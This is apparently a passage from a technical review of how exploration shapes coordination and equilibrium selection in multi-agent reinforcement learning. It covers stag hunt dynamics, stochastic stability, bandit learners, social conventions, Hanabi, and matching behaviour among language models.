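Recent methods rely less on optimism about values and more on controlling when agents seek novelty. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, propose EFXplorer, which lets agents explore only as long as the team's performance holds up. For each action, the algorithm compares two numbers:

- how much better the joint action was for the team than its usual behaviour;
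- how far the novelty that the agent can expect exceeds its current exploration budget.

The agent learns from the task reward if the first number is smaller than the second, and from the novelty reward otherwise. The first number is negative when a joint action harms the team, so an agent whose expected novelty meets or exceeds its budget learns to avoid that action, however novel the result. An agent whose expected novelty is far enough below its budget still learns from the novelty reward. The budget grows when episodes with high novelty also earn above-average team rewards. To measure novelty, the algorithm learns how hard it is to get from one state to another, and rewards an agent for being far from every state it has already visited in the episode.

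Over five runs per task, EFXplorer earned higher returns than the baselines, including the widely used MAPPO, across three sets of cooperative tasks. In one task, eight agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Son and colleagues also tried the usual alternative of adding the novelty reward to the task reward with a fixed weight. In the corridor, a weight of 0.1 worked, but weights of 0.02 and 1 did worse. Performance also fell when they replaced their novelty measure with approximate visit counts, a bonus for random behaviour or a bonus for poor predictions. Measuring the novelty of the whole team's state did worse than measuring it agent by agent, because the joint state has too many dimensions to estimate well.

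However, agents that seek novelty separately may all explore the same places. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) instead rewards each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration. It compares the likelihood of what the agent observed with that of an alternative observation. In continuous tasks with sparse rewards, the agents learned faster and explored more of the regions where they had to coordinate.

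*Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that instead stores the team's high-return episodes and uses them to guide agents back to rewarding states. The algorithm clearly beat MAPPO and DMIX, a relative of QMIX, on three SMAC maps, including the two on which Mahajan and colleagues had reported MAVEN's advantage. The stored episodes can help only after the team has had some success.

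### Newer benchmarks and missing comparisons

The StarCraft results for COE, optimistic epsilon-greedy and MAVEN come from the original SMAC, where each map has fixed teams and starting positions, so a team can win by finding one good opening and repeating it. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the successor, SMACv2, which draws the teams and starting positions at random in every episode, so agents have to adapt their coordination. The main experiments on COE, EMAX, optimistic epsilon-greedy, MAVEN and EFXplorer do not include SMACv2, and it is an open question whether their gains persist on that benchmark.

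The methods have also rarely been compared with one another. Zhao and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues both used MAVEN as a baseline, but Schäfer and colleagues did not test EMAX against COE. Zhang and colleagues compared optimistic epsilon-greedy with neither method, and Son and colleagues compared EFXplorer with an entirely different set of methods. Each method beat QMIX or another common baseline on tasks its designers chose, but these results do not show how the methods rank against one another.

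## How exploration selects among several equilibria

In the climbing game, the two agents receive the same reward, and the difficulty is finding the joint action that maximizes it. In the stag hunt, even players who know the whole payoff table still have to settle on both hunting stag or both hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher payoff if both do it, but is riskier. Exploration affects which convention the players reach, because a partner who explores will sometimes hunt hare instead of stag.

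### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the founders of the theory of equilibrium selection, distinguished two ways in which one equilibrium can be more attractive than another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in the other one. In a game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if leaving it alone costs more than leaving the other one alone. Leaving mutual stag alone costs a hunter 1, and leaving mutual hare alone costs 3. Hare is therefore risk-dominant and stag payoff-dominant. (If the two players have different payoffs, the test multiplies their losses and compares the products.)

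The same two losses make stag the better reply only when the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/4. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the general formula for this threshold, which for the stag hunt is 3/(1 + 3). In any symmetric game of this kind, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with probability 1/2. Early in learning, an agent's partner often behaves much like this.

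### Softmax exploration in the stag hunt

Suppose both hunters use softmax exploration at the same temperature T, and each has learned the true value of its actions given how its partner currently plays. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3.

1. Softmax sets the odds of stag against hare at e^(4p/T) to e^(3/T), which is e^((4p − 3)/T) to 1.
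2. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players hunt stag with the same probability p, so p/(1 − p) = e^((4p − 3)/T). Taking logarithms gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (4p − 3)/T.
3. Solving for the temperature gives T = (4p − 3) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

Any p that makes T positive is an equilibrium at temperature T. Between 1/2 and 3/4, the numerator is negative and the denominator positive, so there are no equilibria. As p rises from 0 to 1/2, both are negative and T rises from 0 to infinity, so every temperature has one mostly-hare equilibrium. Above 3/4, T rises from 0 to a peak of about 0.279 at p ≈ 0.925, then falls back to 0 as p approaches 1. Temperatures below that peak therefore have two more equilibria, while temperatures above it have only the mostly-hare one. The table gives the probability of hunting stag in each equilibrium.

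| Temperature | Mostly hare | Tipping point | Mostly stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.78 | almost 1 |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.27 | almost 0 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.28 | almost 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.44 | none | none |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. At T = 0.2, if both players hunt stag 85% of the time, the softmax reply is 88%, so they drift up towards 99%. If both hunt it 80% of the time, the reply is 73%, and they drift down towards always hunting hare.

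A pair that starts at a temperature of 5 and cools slowly hunts stag 44% of the time at first and 6% when the temperature reaches 1. At 0.28, each player hunts stag about once in 45,000 rounds. The stag equilibrium appears only below that temperature, and its tipping point is above 90% when it first appears, so the pair stays at hare. Cooling faster does not change this outcome, because the players start below one half and the tipping point is never below 3/4.

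A pair that already hunts stag keeps doing so as long as the temperature stays below 0.279. If the temperature rises to 0.3, the stag equilibrium disappears and the pair switches to hunting hare. Lowering the temperature again restores the stag equilibrium, but the pair continues to hunt hare.

Epsilon-greedy agents can explore much more than softmax agents without losing the stag convention. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a stability condition for epsilon-greedy agents, which in this game is (1 − ε/2) × 1 − (ε/2) × 3 > 0, or ε < 1/2. At that limit, the partner still hunts stag in 3/4 of rounds. Softmax is more fragile because its randomness depends on the gap between the two actions' values. When one hunter explores more, stag becomes less attractive to the other, who then explores more too.

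### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved general results about this behaviour. They studied smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time version of Q-learning with softmax exploration. If x is the probability that an agent plays some action, then

(rate of change of x) / x = β (action's reward − agent's average reward) − α (ln x − agent's average of ln x).

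The first term moves probability towards actions with above-average reward, and the second pulls the agent back towards choosing uniformly. The ratio α/β acts as the temperature. The dynamics come to rest at a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent's choices are a softmax response to the other agents' choices, as in the calculation above.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that under smooth Q-learning, each agent's total regret stays below a constant in every game, if the agent's objective includes a reward for randomness. They also prove that the agents converge to quantal response equilibria in weighted potential games. In these games, one function of the joint action, the potential, gives what any player gains by changing its own action, up to a fixed weight for each player. In the stag hunt, the potential is 1 when both players hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 when they choose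 differently. These values match the loss of 1 for a player who alone switches from stag to hare, and the loss of 3 for a player who alone switches from hare to stag.

In effect, the agents climb a function equal to the potential plus the temperature times the entropy of their choices. At a high temperature, this function has a single peak near uniform play. As the temperature falls, that peak moves to mutual hare, where the potential is highest, and a second, lower peak appears at mutual stag.

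Leonardos and Piliouras show that, for any number M, there are potential games in which agents that explore and then stop end up with payoffs M times lower than if they had only exploited, and others in which their payoffs are M times higher. Exploration by one agent can be enough to change the outcome. In the stag hunt, if one hunter starts choosing almost at random, the other's best reply is to hunt hare, and when the first hunter stops exploring, its partner no longer hunts stag.

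Their experiments use three small games. In each of the first two, the players agree on which equilibrium is better.

- In a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for mutual stag, 1.5 for mutual hare and 2 for hunting hare alone, the agents started near mutual stag. They raised exploration to a peak midway and lowered it to zero. They ended at mutual hare with half the payoff.
- In a game where one matching pair pays 1 to each player and the other pays 1.5 and 1.8, the better pair is also risk-dominant, so enough exploration takes the agents to it from any starting point.
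- In the Battle of the Sexes, each player prefers a different equilibrium. With the same exploration schedule for one agent, two different schedules for the other led to two different outcomes.

The third result arises because the set of equilibria has a different shape in different games. In the stag hunt, each player prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does so with a probability above some threshold greater than one half. In any game of this kind, every quantal response equilibrium has either both players above their thresholds or both below one half. No path connects these two groups of equilibria, so once the agents fall from the upper group, slow cooling cannot return them to it. In the Battle of the Sexes the two groups are connected, and which end the agents reach depends on when each of them explores.

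In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) studied how much exploration is needed to remove the dependence on the starting point when there are many players and actions. They drew payoffs at random and varied the correlation between players' payoffs, from zero-sum games to games in which all players get the same reward. Above a critical exploration rate, smooth Q-learning ends at the same point from every start. Below it, players with aligned interests end at one of several points, depending on where they began, while players with opposed interests can move chaotically without settling.

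The critical exploration rate rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their payoffs. For many players with identical payoffs, it is about twice the rate for zero-sum games. Groups with common interests therefore need the most exploration before the outcome stops depending on where they started. The single equilibrium that remains may still be a poor one. In the stag hunt, the only equilibrium above T = 0.279 has the players mostly hunting hare.

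Chan and colleagues also find that softmax agents can effectively stop trying some actions. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, but as the number of actions N grows, a fixed share of them receive much less than 1/N. This share is typically below 1% above the critical rate, but can be large below it.

### Counting mistakes

The softmax calculation gives the equilibria at each temperature and the one reached by cooling, but not how long a group stays at an equilibrium when small random errors keep disturbing it. In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob worked this out by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium.

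Suppose that 100 hunters meet in random pairs every round. Each usually plays the best reply to the previous round's mix of choices but, with a small probability ε, does the opposite by mistake. Stag is the best reply when more than 3/4 of the population hunts stag, and hare is the best reply when less than 3/4 does. It therefore takes 26 mistakes in one round to move the population from all stag to hare, but 76 to move it from all hare to stag.

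As the error rate ε approaches zero, the chance of 26 simultaneous mistakes shrinks like ε^26 and the chance of 76 shrinks like ε^76. In this limit, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time stays above zero in the limit, so hare is stochastically stable and stag is not.

Young's version also works for two players. *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Wang and Sandholm, 2003) describes it as adaptive play. Each player remembers the last m rounds, picks k of them at random, and plays the best reply to what the partner did in those k rounds. If m is at least 4k, the players reach a convention with probability 1. With k = 10, hare is the best reply once a sample contains three hares, and stag is the best reply once it contains eight stags. Three mistakes by one player can therefore end the stag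 convention, but it takes eight to end the hare convention.

When a game has more than two conventions, Young considers, for each convention, every way of drawing paths that lead to it from all the others, and adds up the mistakes each way requires. The smallest total is the convention's stochastic potential, and the stochastically stable conventions are those with the lowest potential. If players err with a small probability ε, they spend at least a share 1 − Cε of their time in those conventions, where C is a constant. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same method to learning rules in general.

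### Objections to the count

The argument assumes that errors are rare and equally likely. When errors are rare, a population can take a very long time to reach the predicted equilibrium. If each of the 100 hunters errs 1% of the time, the chance that 26 or more err in the same round is about 3 in 10^29. A population that starts out hunting stag will therefore still be hunting it at the end of any realistic run, although hare is stochastically stable. Two players with short memories need far fewer mistakes to switch equilibrium, and groups in which agents meet only their neighbours can switch faster than well-mixed ones.

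Real learners also make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues compare uniform errors with softmax-like errors, whose probability falls exponentially with the payoff lost. In the stag hunt, the first hunter to leave the stag convention loses 1, later ones lose less, and the loss reaches 0 when a quarter have left. The total loss is ½ × ¼ × 1 = 0.125 per member of the population. For leaving the hare convention, it is ½ × ¾ × 3 = 1.125. The ratio is nine to one, compared with three to one under uniform errors, so softmax-like errors favour hare even more.

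Other changes reverse the result. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent can value a random reward R at

(1/β) ln(average of e^(βR))

instead of at its average. A positive β gives extra weight to high rewards and makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative β makes it risk-averse. With β = 1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag half of the time values stag at about 3.3, more than the 3 from hare. The share of stag hunters needed to make stag the better reply becomes (e^(3β) − 1)/(e^(4β) − 1), which is 3/4 at β = 0 and about 0.36 at β = 1. It falls below one half when β exceeds about 0.61, and from there on uniform errors select stag. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that increasing β shifts the outcome from the safe equilibrium to the payoff-dominant one under both kinds of error. If one equilibrium is both safest and best-paying, it is stable at every β.

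A risk-seeking agent keeps overvaluing stag however many times its partner has chosen hare, whereas the optimism of a UCB rule fades with experience.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, where two agents gather resources before they meet. Their risk-aversion setting determined which equilibrium they learned. Agents that learned to hunt stag did much worse when their partner acted partly at random, while hare hunters were barely affected. Hunting stag together gave each agent a reward of 4, and hunting hare gave 2 whatever the partner did. Stag was therefore the better choice only if the partner hunted stag with probability above one half. At this threshold neither equilibrium was risk-dominant, so a weak preference for safety could determine which one the agents learned.

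Errors can also depend on how well an agent is doing. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study agents that explore less when they are satisfied.

1. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a softmax reply to it for a long epoch.
2. At the end of the epoch, it may test whether what it observed fits its belief. If not, it draws a new belief at random.
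3. If the belief fits, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the long-run payoff it expects, and f is an increasing function.

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, studies one-shot matrix games. In the stag hunt with f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01, a player settled on stag explores after about one test in 100 million, and a player settled on hare after about one in a million. One player's exploration is enough to upset either convention, because the partner's belief then fails its test and the partner also draws a new belief. How long a convention lasts therefore depends on how likely the first mistake is, not on how many mistakes are needed to upset it, and the pair spends most of its time at stag.

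Wang and Wu prove that in the limit of rare exploration such agents settle on approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible. The function f can differ between players, which gives an advantage to those who explore more. In an example from the 2025 paper, there are two equilibria, one giving player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and the other the reverse. If player 2 subtracts 0.1 from its payoff before computing its exploration rate, it explores a little more at every payoff, and the only stable outcome is the one that gives it 2.

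Outcomes that are better for the players may be worse for others. Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other well enough, even the least profitable firm earns more in every stable outcome than it would under ordinary competition.

Learning is slow in all of these results. With ξ = 0.01, a pair playing hare needs on the order of a million tests to leave that equilibrium, and each test follows an epoch long enough to make testing errors rare.

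### Rules designed to find the better convention

Wang and Sandholm wanted agents to reach a good convention in time polynomial in the size of the game. Their two agents do not know the payoffs, receive noisy rewards and may prefer different conventions. For example, two people bargain over a coin. Each can demand 0.4 or 0.6 of it or opt out, and bargaining costs 0.1. Both deals that split the whole coin are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other convention is better for one person without being worse for the other. It is also a convention for both to opt out, but then each gets 0.

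If the agents see each other's payoffs, they first choose actions at random until their payoff estimates are accurate enough to identify every convention. They then set the payoff of every joint action that is not a Pareto-optimal convention to zero and use a version of adaptive play on the altered table. In the stag hunt, only mutual stag keeps its payoff, so hunting hare always yields zero.

The problem is harder when each agent sees the other's actions but not the other's payoffs, because it cannot tell which conventions are Pareto-optimal. Each agent then keeps its own payoff where its action is the best reply to the partner's, and sets the rest to zero. In the stag hunt, 1 is first added to every payoff so that all are positive. After the other payoffs are set to zero, mutual stag gives 5, mutual hare gives 4, and a hunter who takes a hare while the partner hunts stag gets 0 instead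 of 4. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag is now the better reply when 5p > 4(1 − p), or p > 4/9. This makes stag risk-dominant, so by Young's theorem random errors lead to the better convention.

The last difficulty is that both agents must stop making errors at the same moment, since if one stops alone, the other may still be searching. Wang and Sandholm's agents feed their shared record of past actions into the same hash function, which gives both the same random-looking numbers. They use these numbers to run a procedure that picks each convention as often as it would occur in the long run, and both commit to the chosen convention in the same round. They learn a convention close to Pareto-optimal with probability at least 1 − 2δ − Cε, where δ is the chance of misjudging the payoffs and ε is the error rate.

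The guarantee covers two agents that run the same algorithm, can see each other's actions and play a game with a single state. An independent learner could not use the method, because it does not see mismatches and so cannot exclude their payoffs.

### Slow and error-prone learners

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports simulations in which simpler agents often find the better convention. Two agents repeatedly chose between stag and hare, where mutual stag paid 4 and hare always paid 1. Each agent started by choosing stag with probability 1/2. After each round, it raised the probability of the action it had just played in proportion to a learning rate α times the total reward that action had earned. Over 1,000 runs per setting, agents ended at mutual stag in about half of the runs with α = 1 and in about 90% with α = 0.1. Fast learners also did better if they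 sometimes played the opposite of the action they had chosen, and the best rate of these errors was 20% to 30%.

Fast learners fail to settle on stag when their first few rounds go badly. Playing hare always earns something, which makes the learner more likely to play it again. Playing stag helps only if the partner also plays it, and both play stag in a quarter of the early rounds. A slow learner averages over more rounds before it commits to an action.

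With payoffs of 4 for stag and 1 for hare, stag is the better reply whenever the partner hunts it more than a quarter of the time. Stag is therefore both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, although the paper describes hare as the risk-dominant choice. The result shows that slow learning protects agents from early bad luck, but not that it overcomes risk dominance.

The learning rule suggests that slow learners would not always drift towards stag. If both players start with even odds, stag initially earns an average of 4 × 1/4 = 1 per round and hare earns 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so very slow learners drift towards stag. If hare paid 3, as in the running example, it would earn 1.5 per round and they would drift towards hare. From this start, slow learners favour stag only if it pays more than twice as much as hare, which is the condition for stag to be risk-dominant.

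The paper compares the simulations with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds of a stag hunt with the same four-to-one ratio. The players did not know the rewards at the start. Both went for the stag in 56% of rounds, both went for the hare in 27%, and they chose differently in the rest. Unlike the simulated agents, the players could watch each other move across the screen.

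### Bandit rules in coordination games

UCB agents can escape the hare convention for a different reason. Suppose two UCB1 learners play the stag hunt with noiseless payoffs and break ties in opposite ways, with the bonus scaled to the payoff range of 0 to 4. In round 1 the first hunts stag and the second hunts hare, and in round 2 they swap. Both have now recorded 0 for stag and 3 for hare, and a greedy learner with the same record would hunt hare permanently.

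But their records are identical, so from round 3 they always choose the same action. They hunt hare for three rounds. By round 6 the bonus for stag has grown enough to make up for its average of 0, and both hunt stag and earn 4. They also hunt stag together every later time they try it, so its average rises towards 4 and passes 3 at the fifth trial. The pair settles on stag and tries hare less and less often.

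After round 2, risk dominance has no influence on two UCB learners in lockstep, because it concerns what happens when the players' choices differ. These learners reach only the two joint actions in which their choices match. Two softmax learners that start at a high temperature reach all four joint actions and learn that stag is a poor choice. Douglas and colleagues prove that lockstep, once begun, is permanent for any deterministic bandit rule whose choices do not depend on the order of past rewards.

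Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tested widely used deterministic and randomized bandit rules in five two-player matrix games with unknown payoffs and noisy rewards. Pairs of deterministic agents often coordinated on the best equilibrium more easily, especially when both used the same rule. Randomized rules did better when a game had many optimal joint actions.

The lockstep argument probably explains both findings. Identical deterministic agents do well when they can reach the best outcome by acting alike. If several joint actions are equally good, deterministic agents with different histories can aim for different ones and, without randomness to break the pattern, repeatedly fail to coordinate, as the UCB learners in the climbing game did when they settled on (b, c).

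Noise in the rewards has a similar effect, and the Mila researchers found that it often helped stabilise learning. But noise can also disrupt coordination between agents that had been making the same choices at the same time. If two UCB hunters receive different random rewards, their records diverge, and one may try hare while the other waits for the deer.

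## How conventions form and spread in groups

Two UCB learners can become synchronized because they play every round together. In a large group, each agent keeps meeting different partners, so any two agents have different records. A convention forms only if many agents, each with a separate record, come to favour the same action.

### Keeping the action that has paid more

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how conventions could form when nobody is in charge. In each round of their model, two of n agents, chosen at random, play a coordination game in which both earn 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they do not. Each agent may use only its own past actions and payoffs to choose an action. It may not use the actions' names, because a designer could then tell every agent to choose "left".

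Under the highest cumulative reward (HCR) rule, an agent switches when the other action's total payoff over the last m rounds is higher than its current action's total. For example, say two drivers who meet each get +1 if they keep to the same side and −1 if they don't. A driver who keeps left has met three others who keep left and four who keep right. Left has a total of −1 and right, still untried, has a total of 0, so the driver switches. If the next two drivers keep left, right falls to −2 and the driver switches back. HCR has no random exploration, but an agent tries something else when its losses outweigh its gains.

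In this game, HCR amounts to copying the majority. The driver has now met five others who keep left and four who keep right, and so keeps left. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that HCR and majority copying always agree when there are two actions.

They also prove that, given enough rounds, the probability that all the agents share one action comes as close to 1 as desired, and that the group then never leaves this convention. The proof describes a lucky sequence of meetings:

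1. Two agents who already use the same action meet each other again and again, until everyone else's memory of past payoffs has run out.
2. One of the two meets a third agent. If their actions differ, the third agent's total drops to −1 and it switches.
3. The first two meet again, which makes up for any loss, and then repeat step 2 with the next agent.

Such a sequence is extremely unlikely in any given stretch of play, but it has some chance of occurring, so it eventually does.

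The theorem also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each −2, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −3. When two defectors meet, their negative payoffs push them towards cooperating. Once everyone cooperates, nobody tries defecting and learns that it would give 3. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that the result depends on which payoffs are positive and which are negative. If every payoff were 3 higher, mutual defection would give 1 and defectors would have no reason to switch. HCR was also so slow to reach cooperation in simulations that Shoham and Tennenholtz call it useless for most practical purposes.

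Conventions form much faster in the coordination game. No rule of this kind can bring a group of n agents to a convention in fewer than about ½ n ln n meetings (about 230 for 100 agents), because until then some agents will probably have met nobody. In 3,010 of 4,000 simulated runs with 100 agents that remembered everything, more than 85% of the agents agreed after 800 meetings.

Forgetting old meetings helped agents agree. When agents erased their records each time they switched, the figure rose to 3,298 runs. When they remembered only the last 2n to 3n rounds, the whole group agreed in fewer than 3n log n meetings, which is within a constant factor of the lower bound. Old meetings show what others used to do, so discarding them helps for the same reason that discarding old rewards helps learners in a changing bandit. But a very short memory gives an agent too small a sample.

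### Learning from strangers

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau replaced HCR with reinforcement learning and studied whether the whole population ends up with the same policy when several would be equally good. Each agent learns one policy from games against many partners.

In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau extended this model to 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Each player received 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. In every iteration, each agent played at least once against a random agent within a set distance. After 145 iterations, agents were still trying both actions. By iteration 355, agents with only four neighbours had begun to favour one side of the road, while agents that could meet anyone in the group showed a weaker preference. By iteration 480, many more of the four-neighbour agents had settled on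 a side.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents in small neighbourhoods agreed on a convention faster because they met the same few partners often. The researchers had thought that rival local conventions might form and delay agreement. However, Sen and Airiau found that two populations that seldom interact can develop different norms.

The agents are epsilon-greedy and never stop exploring, which limits their average payoff. With ε = 0.1, each agent takes the wrong side in 5% of its games, so two agents mismatch 9.5% of the time and the average payoff is about 3.5 instead of 4. Mukherjee and colleagues count a norm as established when the average payoff reaches 3.5, so a group with a slightly higher ε would never meet this test, even if every member preferred the same side.

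Replacing one learner with an agent that always drove on the right did not change how quickly the group agreed. Replacing two or more sped up agreement, and replacing four, less than 2% of the group, had the largest effect.

When the possible conventions are not equally good, constant exploration favours the safer, or risk-dominant, one. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) reports simulations of groups of 50 epsilon-greedy learners (ε = 0.1) that played with their neighbours in a network and averaged their past rewards. The groups settled on the risk-dominant convention whenever the game had one, even if another convention gave higher rewards. Young's theory of stochastic stability predicts the same outcome for agents who, unlike Zschache's, know the payoffs and see what others did.

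Agreeing on a convention is also difficult when there are very many to choose from. In *Efficient Convention Emergence through Decoupled Reinforcement Social Learning with Teacher-Student Mechanism*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2018) studied agents that must agree on a vocabulary. With ten concepts and ten words there are 10^10 possible vocabularies, so agents that treat each complete vocabulary as one action cannot try them all. Earlier learning methods had handled up to about six conventions. The agents in this study learned a word for each concept separately, which left 100 values to estimate. They also used their neighbours' estimates and asked more experienced agents for advice. In simulations, they agreed faster than agents using earlier methods.

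### Joint exploration when tastes differ

In all these models, an agent can try any convention by choosing an action. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which no agent can try one alone. Twenty-four agents move around a grid of berry plants in five colours. Each agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can also replant an unripe berry in a different colour or use a beam to remove another agent temporarily.

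The more berries of one colour there are, the faster berries of that colour ripen, and the effect grows steeply. Everyone therefore eats most if the whole field is a single colour, but a lone agent who plants a few red berries barely changes how fast they ripen. Planting also takes time the agent could have spent eating. Each agent has its own neural network and is model-free, meaning it learns from the rewards that followed its past behaviour and does not plan ahead.

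Köster and colleagues separated two obstacles by changing the starting field and the agents' tastes.

- **The free-rider problem.** All 24 agents preferred the same colour, but the field started with five colours in equal shares. The agents planted their favourite until it covered about 58% of the field. Beyond that point each did better by eating while others planted, so the field never became a single colour.
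- **The start-up problem.** Four groups of six preferred different colours. The agents worked against one another, used the beam more and ate much less. When Köster and colleagues made one group larger, planting of the most common colour stayed very low up to a certain group size and then rose quickly. A large group made success possible but did not guarantee it.

In longer runs, groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents each began by planting their favourite colour. The largest group preferred red, and the blue group and later the yellow group learned to plant red too. The agents that switched received half as much reward per berry, which can still increase their total reward if the berries ripen more than twice as fast.

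A small group could also prevail if its preference was strong enough. When 8 agents faced 16, very high rewards for the smaller group's favourite colour shifted the field towards that colour. But contrary to what Köster and colleagues had predicted, a group did better when all its members had the same strength of preference than when a few members had much stronger preferences than the rest and the average was the same.

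Once a convention exists, exploration may not be enough to change it. Agents that started in a field of only yellow berries left it yellow even when they all preferred red. An all-red field would have been better for everyone, but the first agents to replant would have received less reward while red berries were still scarce and slow to ripen.

### Sharing a limited resource

Some groups do best when their members act differently. In the Minority Game, an odd number of players each decide whether to go to a bar, and those who make the less common choice win a point. Identical deterministic players would all make the same choice and lose, like the UCB players who collide in every round.

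*Optimal coordination of resources* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) simulated 101 Q-learners in this game. Each knew how many players had gone to the bar in the previous round and chose by softmax at a fixed temperature. The best possible result is an attendance of 50 or 51 in every round. If everyone tossed a coin, attendance would typically differ from half the group by about five.

| Temperature | What the group does |
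|---|---|
| close to 0 | often repeats a cycle of poor attendances; reaches 50 or 51 in about 30% of runs |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | always settles at 50 or 51 |
| just above 0.24 to about 5 | loses the pattern, and for part of this range does worse than coin-tossing |
| above about 5 | does as well as coin-tossing |

With almost no randomness, an agent turns its first small success into a fixed habit, and the group gets stuck in whichever cycle these habits produce. A little randomness breaks the cycles, and the agents sort themselves into 50 who always go, 50 who never go and one who keeps switching. Rewards widen the gap between the values that each of the 100 settled agents estimates for going and not going, until softmax hardly ever picks the lower-valued action, even though the temperature has not changed. At higher temperatures, these preferences are too weak to last.

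The agent who switches makes whichever side it joins the larger one, so it always loses, while each of the others wins half the time. The group has settled on an assignment of roles, like the players who avoid collisions by taking separate arms, but this one is unfair, and chance decides who gets the bad role. The range of good temperatures hardly changed in groups of up to 1,001 agents, but it depends on the learning settings, and Zheng and colleagues have no theory that predicts it.

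### When an action is also a message

Exploration does more harm when teammates read meaning into each other's actions. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five coloured stacks of cards in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number, so they use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning. For example, a group might agree that a hint about a single card means "play it now".

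Suppose a convention reserves one of 20 actions to signal a situation that arises once in 100 turns. If teammates never explore, a player who sees the action can be certain of the situation. If they choose at random on 10% of turns, they take the action by chance on 0.5% of turns and deliberately on 0.9%, so a player who sees it can be only about 65% sure of what it means. Acting on the signal will often go wrong, and the players may learn to ignore it before they stop exploring. Less exploration would make the signal clearer but the convention harder to discover.

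The Simplified Action Decoder, a method by Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster, avoids this conflict. During training, an exploring agent makes its random move, but its teammates also see the greedy action, the one it would have taken without exploring. They can interpret the greedy action and still learn from how the random move affected the game. After training, agents stop exploring and play their greedy actions, so teammates no longer need an extra channel to see them.

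Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) report in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* that agents with conventions added to their action space scored 22.06 out of 25 with five players. The best of three earlier learning methods had scored 16.8, and the best hand-written program 24.89. Training took billions of samples and 72 hours on at least 40 processor cores and two high-end graphics cards. Learned agents that also searched over possible moves later beat the best hand-written programs with two players and came within 4% of them with five.

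These scores come from self-play, in which agents train and play with the same partners. Another team trained by the same method may use the same hint to mean something else. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players get a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine and score 1. Two strangers who each learned to pull one of the nine match once in nine times, for an average of 0.11, when they could have scored 0.9 by both pulling the tenth.

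Other-Play randomly relabels the equivalent parts of the game for one of the partners during training. In Hanabi, for example, red might become blue. A convention that relies on a particular colour then fails in training, just as it would with an unfamiliar partner, so agents learn conventions that still work after relabelling. The designer has to know which parts of the game are equivalent. Bredell and colleagues say that Other-Play agents cooperated well with agents from other training runs, but that the work did not focus on more than two players.

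Bredell and colleagues instead give agents conventions that human players already use. When one agent starts a convention, the next agent gets a new action that lets it continue the convention or decline. The agents then only have to learn when each convention is useful, rather than discover a sequence of matching moves by exploring. This shortened training, raised final scores in games with three to five players and helped agents from different training runs play together. They leave the question of how agents could discover such conventions themselves to later work.

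### Conventions among language models

Copies of a language model share tendencies before they interact, as partners from the same training run do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended prompts, such as naming a city. Some players had a reason to match another player's answer, and others had a reason to avoid it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

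| | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 72% | 27% |
| Two people | 31% | 4% |

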